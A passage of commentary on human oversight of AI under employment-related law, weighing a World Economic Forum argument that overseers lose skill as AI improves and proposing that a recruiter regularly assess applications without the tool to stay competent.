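Both laws assume that the employer can find someone competent. The World Economic Forum article argues that this will become harder as AI improves. People learn to judge a contract or an application by doing the work. The better the AI is, the more of that work they hand over, so they get less practice and become less able to notice when it is wrong.

The flight simulator studies cited in the article don't support this very well. Professional pilots in those studies made errors about 55% of the time in situations where the information they needed was available to them. Because they were working pilots, the result is better evidence of misplaced trust than of lost skill. The studies of endoscopists are more relevant, but their results conflict on whether skill declines. The argument also leaves out the possibility that fewer errors get through with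 a better tool, even if overseers catch a smaller share of them.

Still, the risk is plausible, and AI literacy doesn't address it. A recruiter may know how language models fail but have forgotten how to recognise a good application. Article 26 is more helpful because it requires overseers to be competent. A deployer could reasonably read this as a continuing duty, although the article sets no schedule for checking that overseers are still competent.

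The article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots must do, and rules requiring overseers to show that they can override it. The supermarket chain could combine the two by having its recruiter assess 50 of every 1,000 applications before seeing the tool's assessment. At ten minutes each, these 50 would take a little over eight hours. The recruiter would stay in practice, and a colleague could check each disagreement to see whether the recruiter or the tool was wrong.
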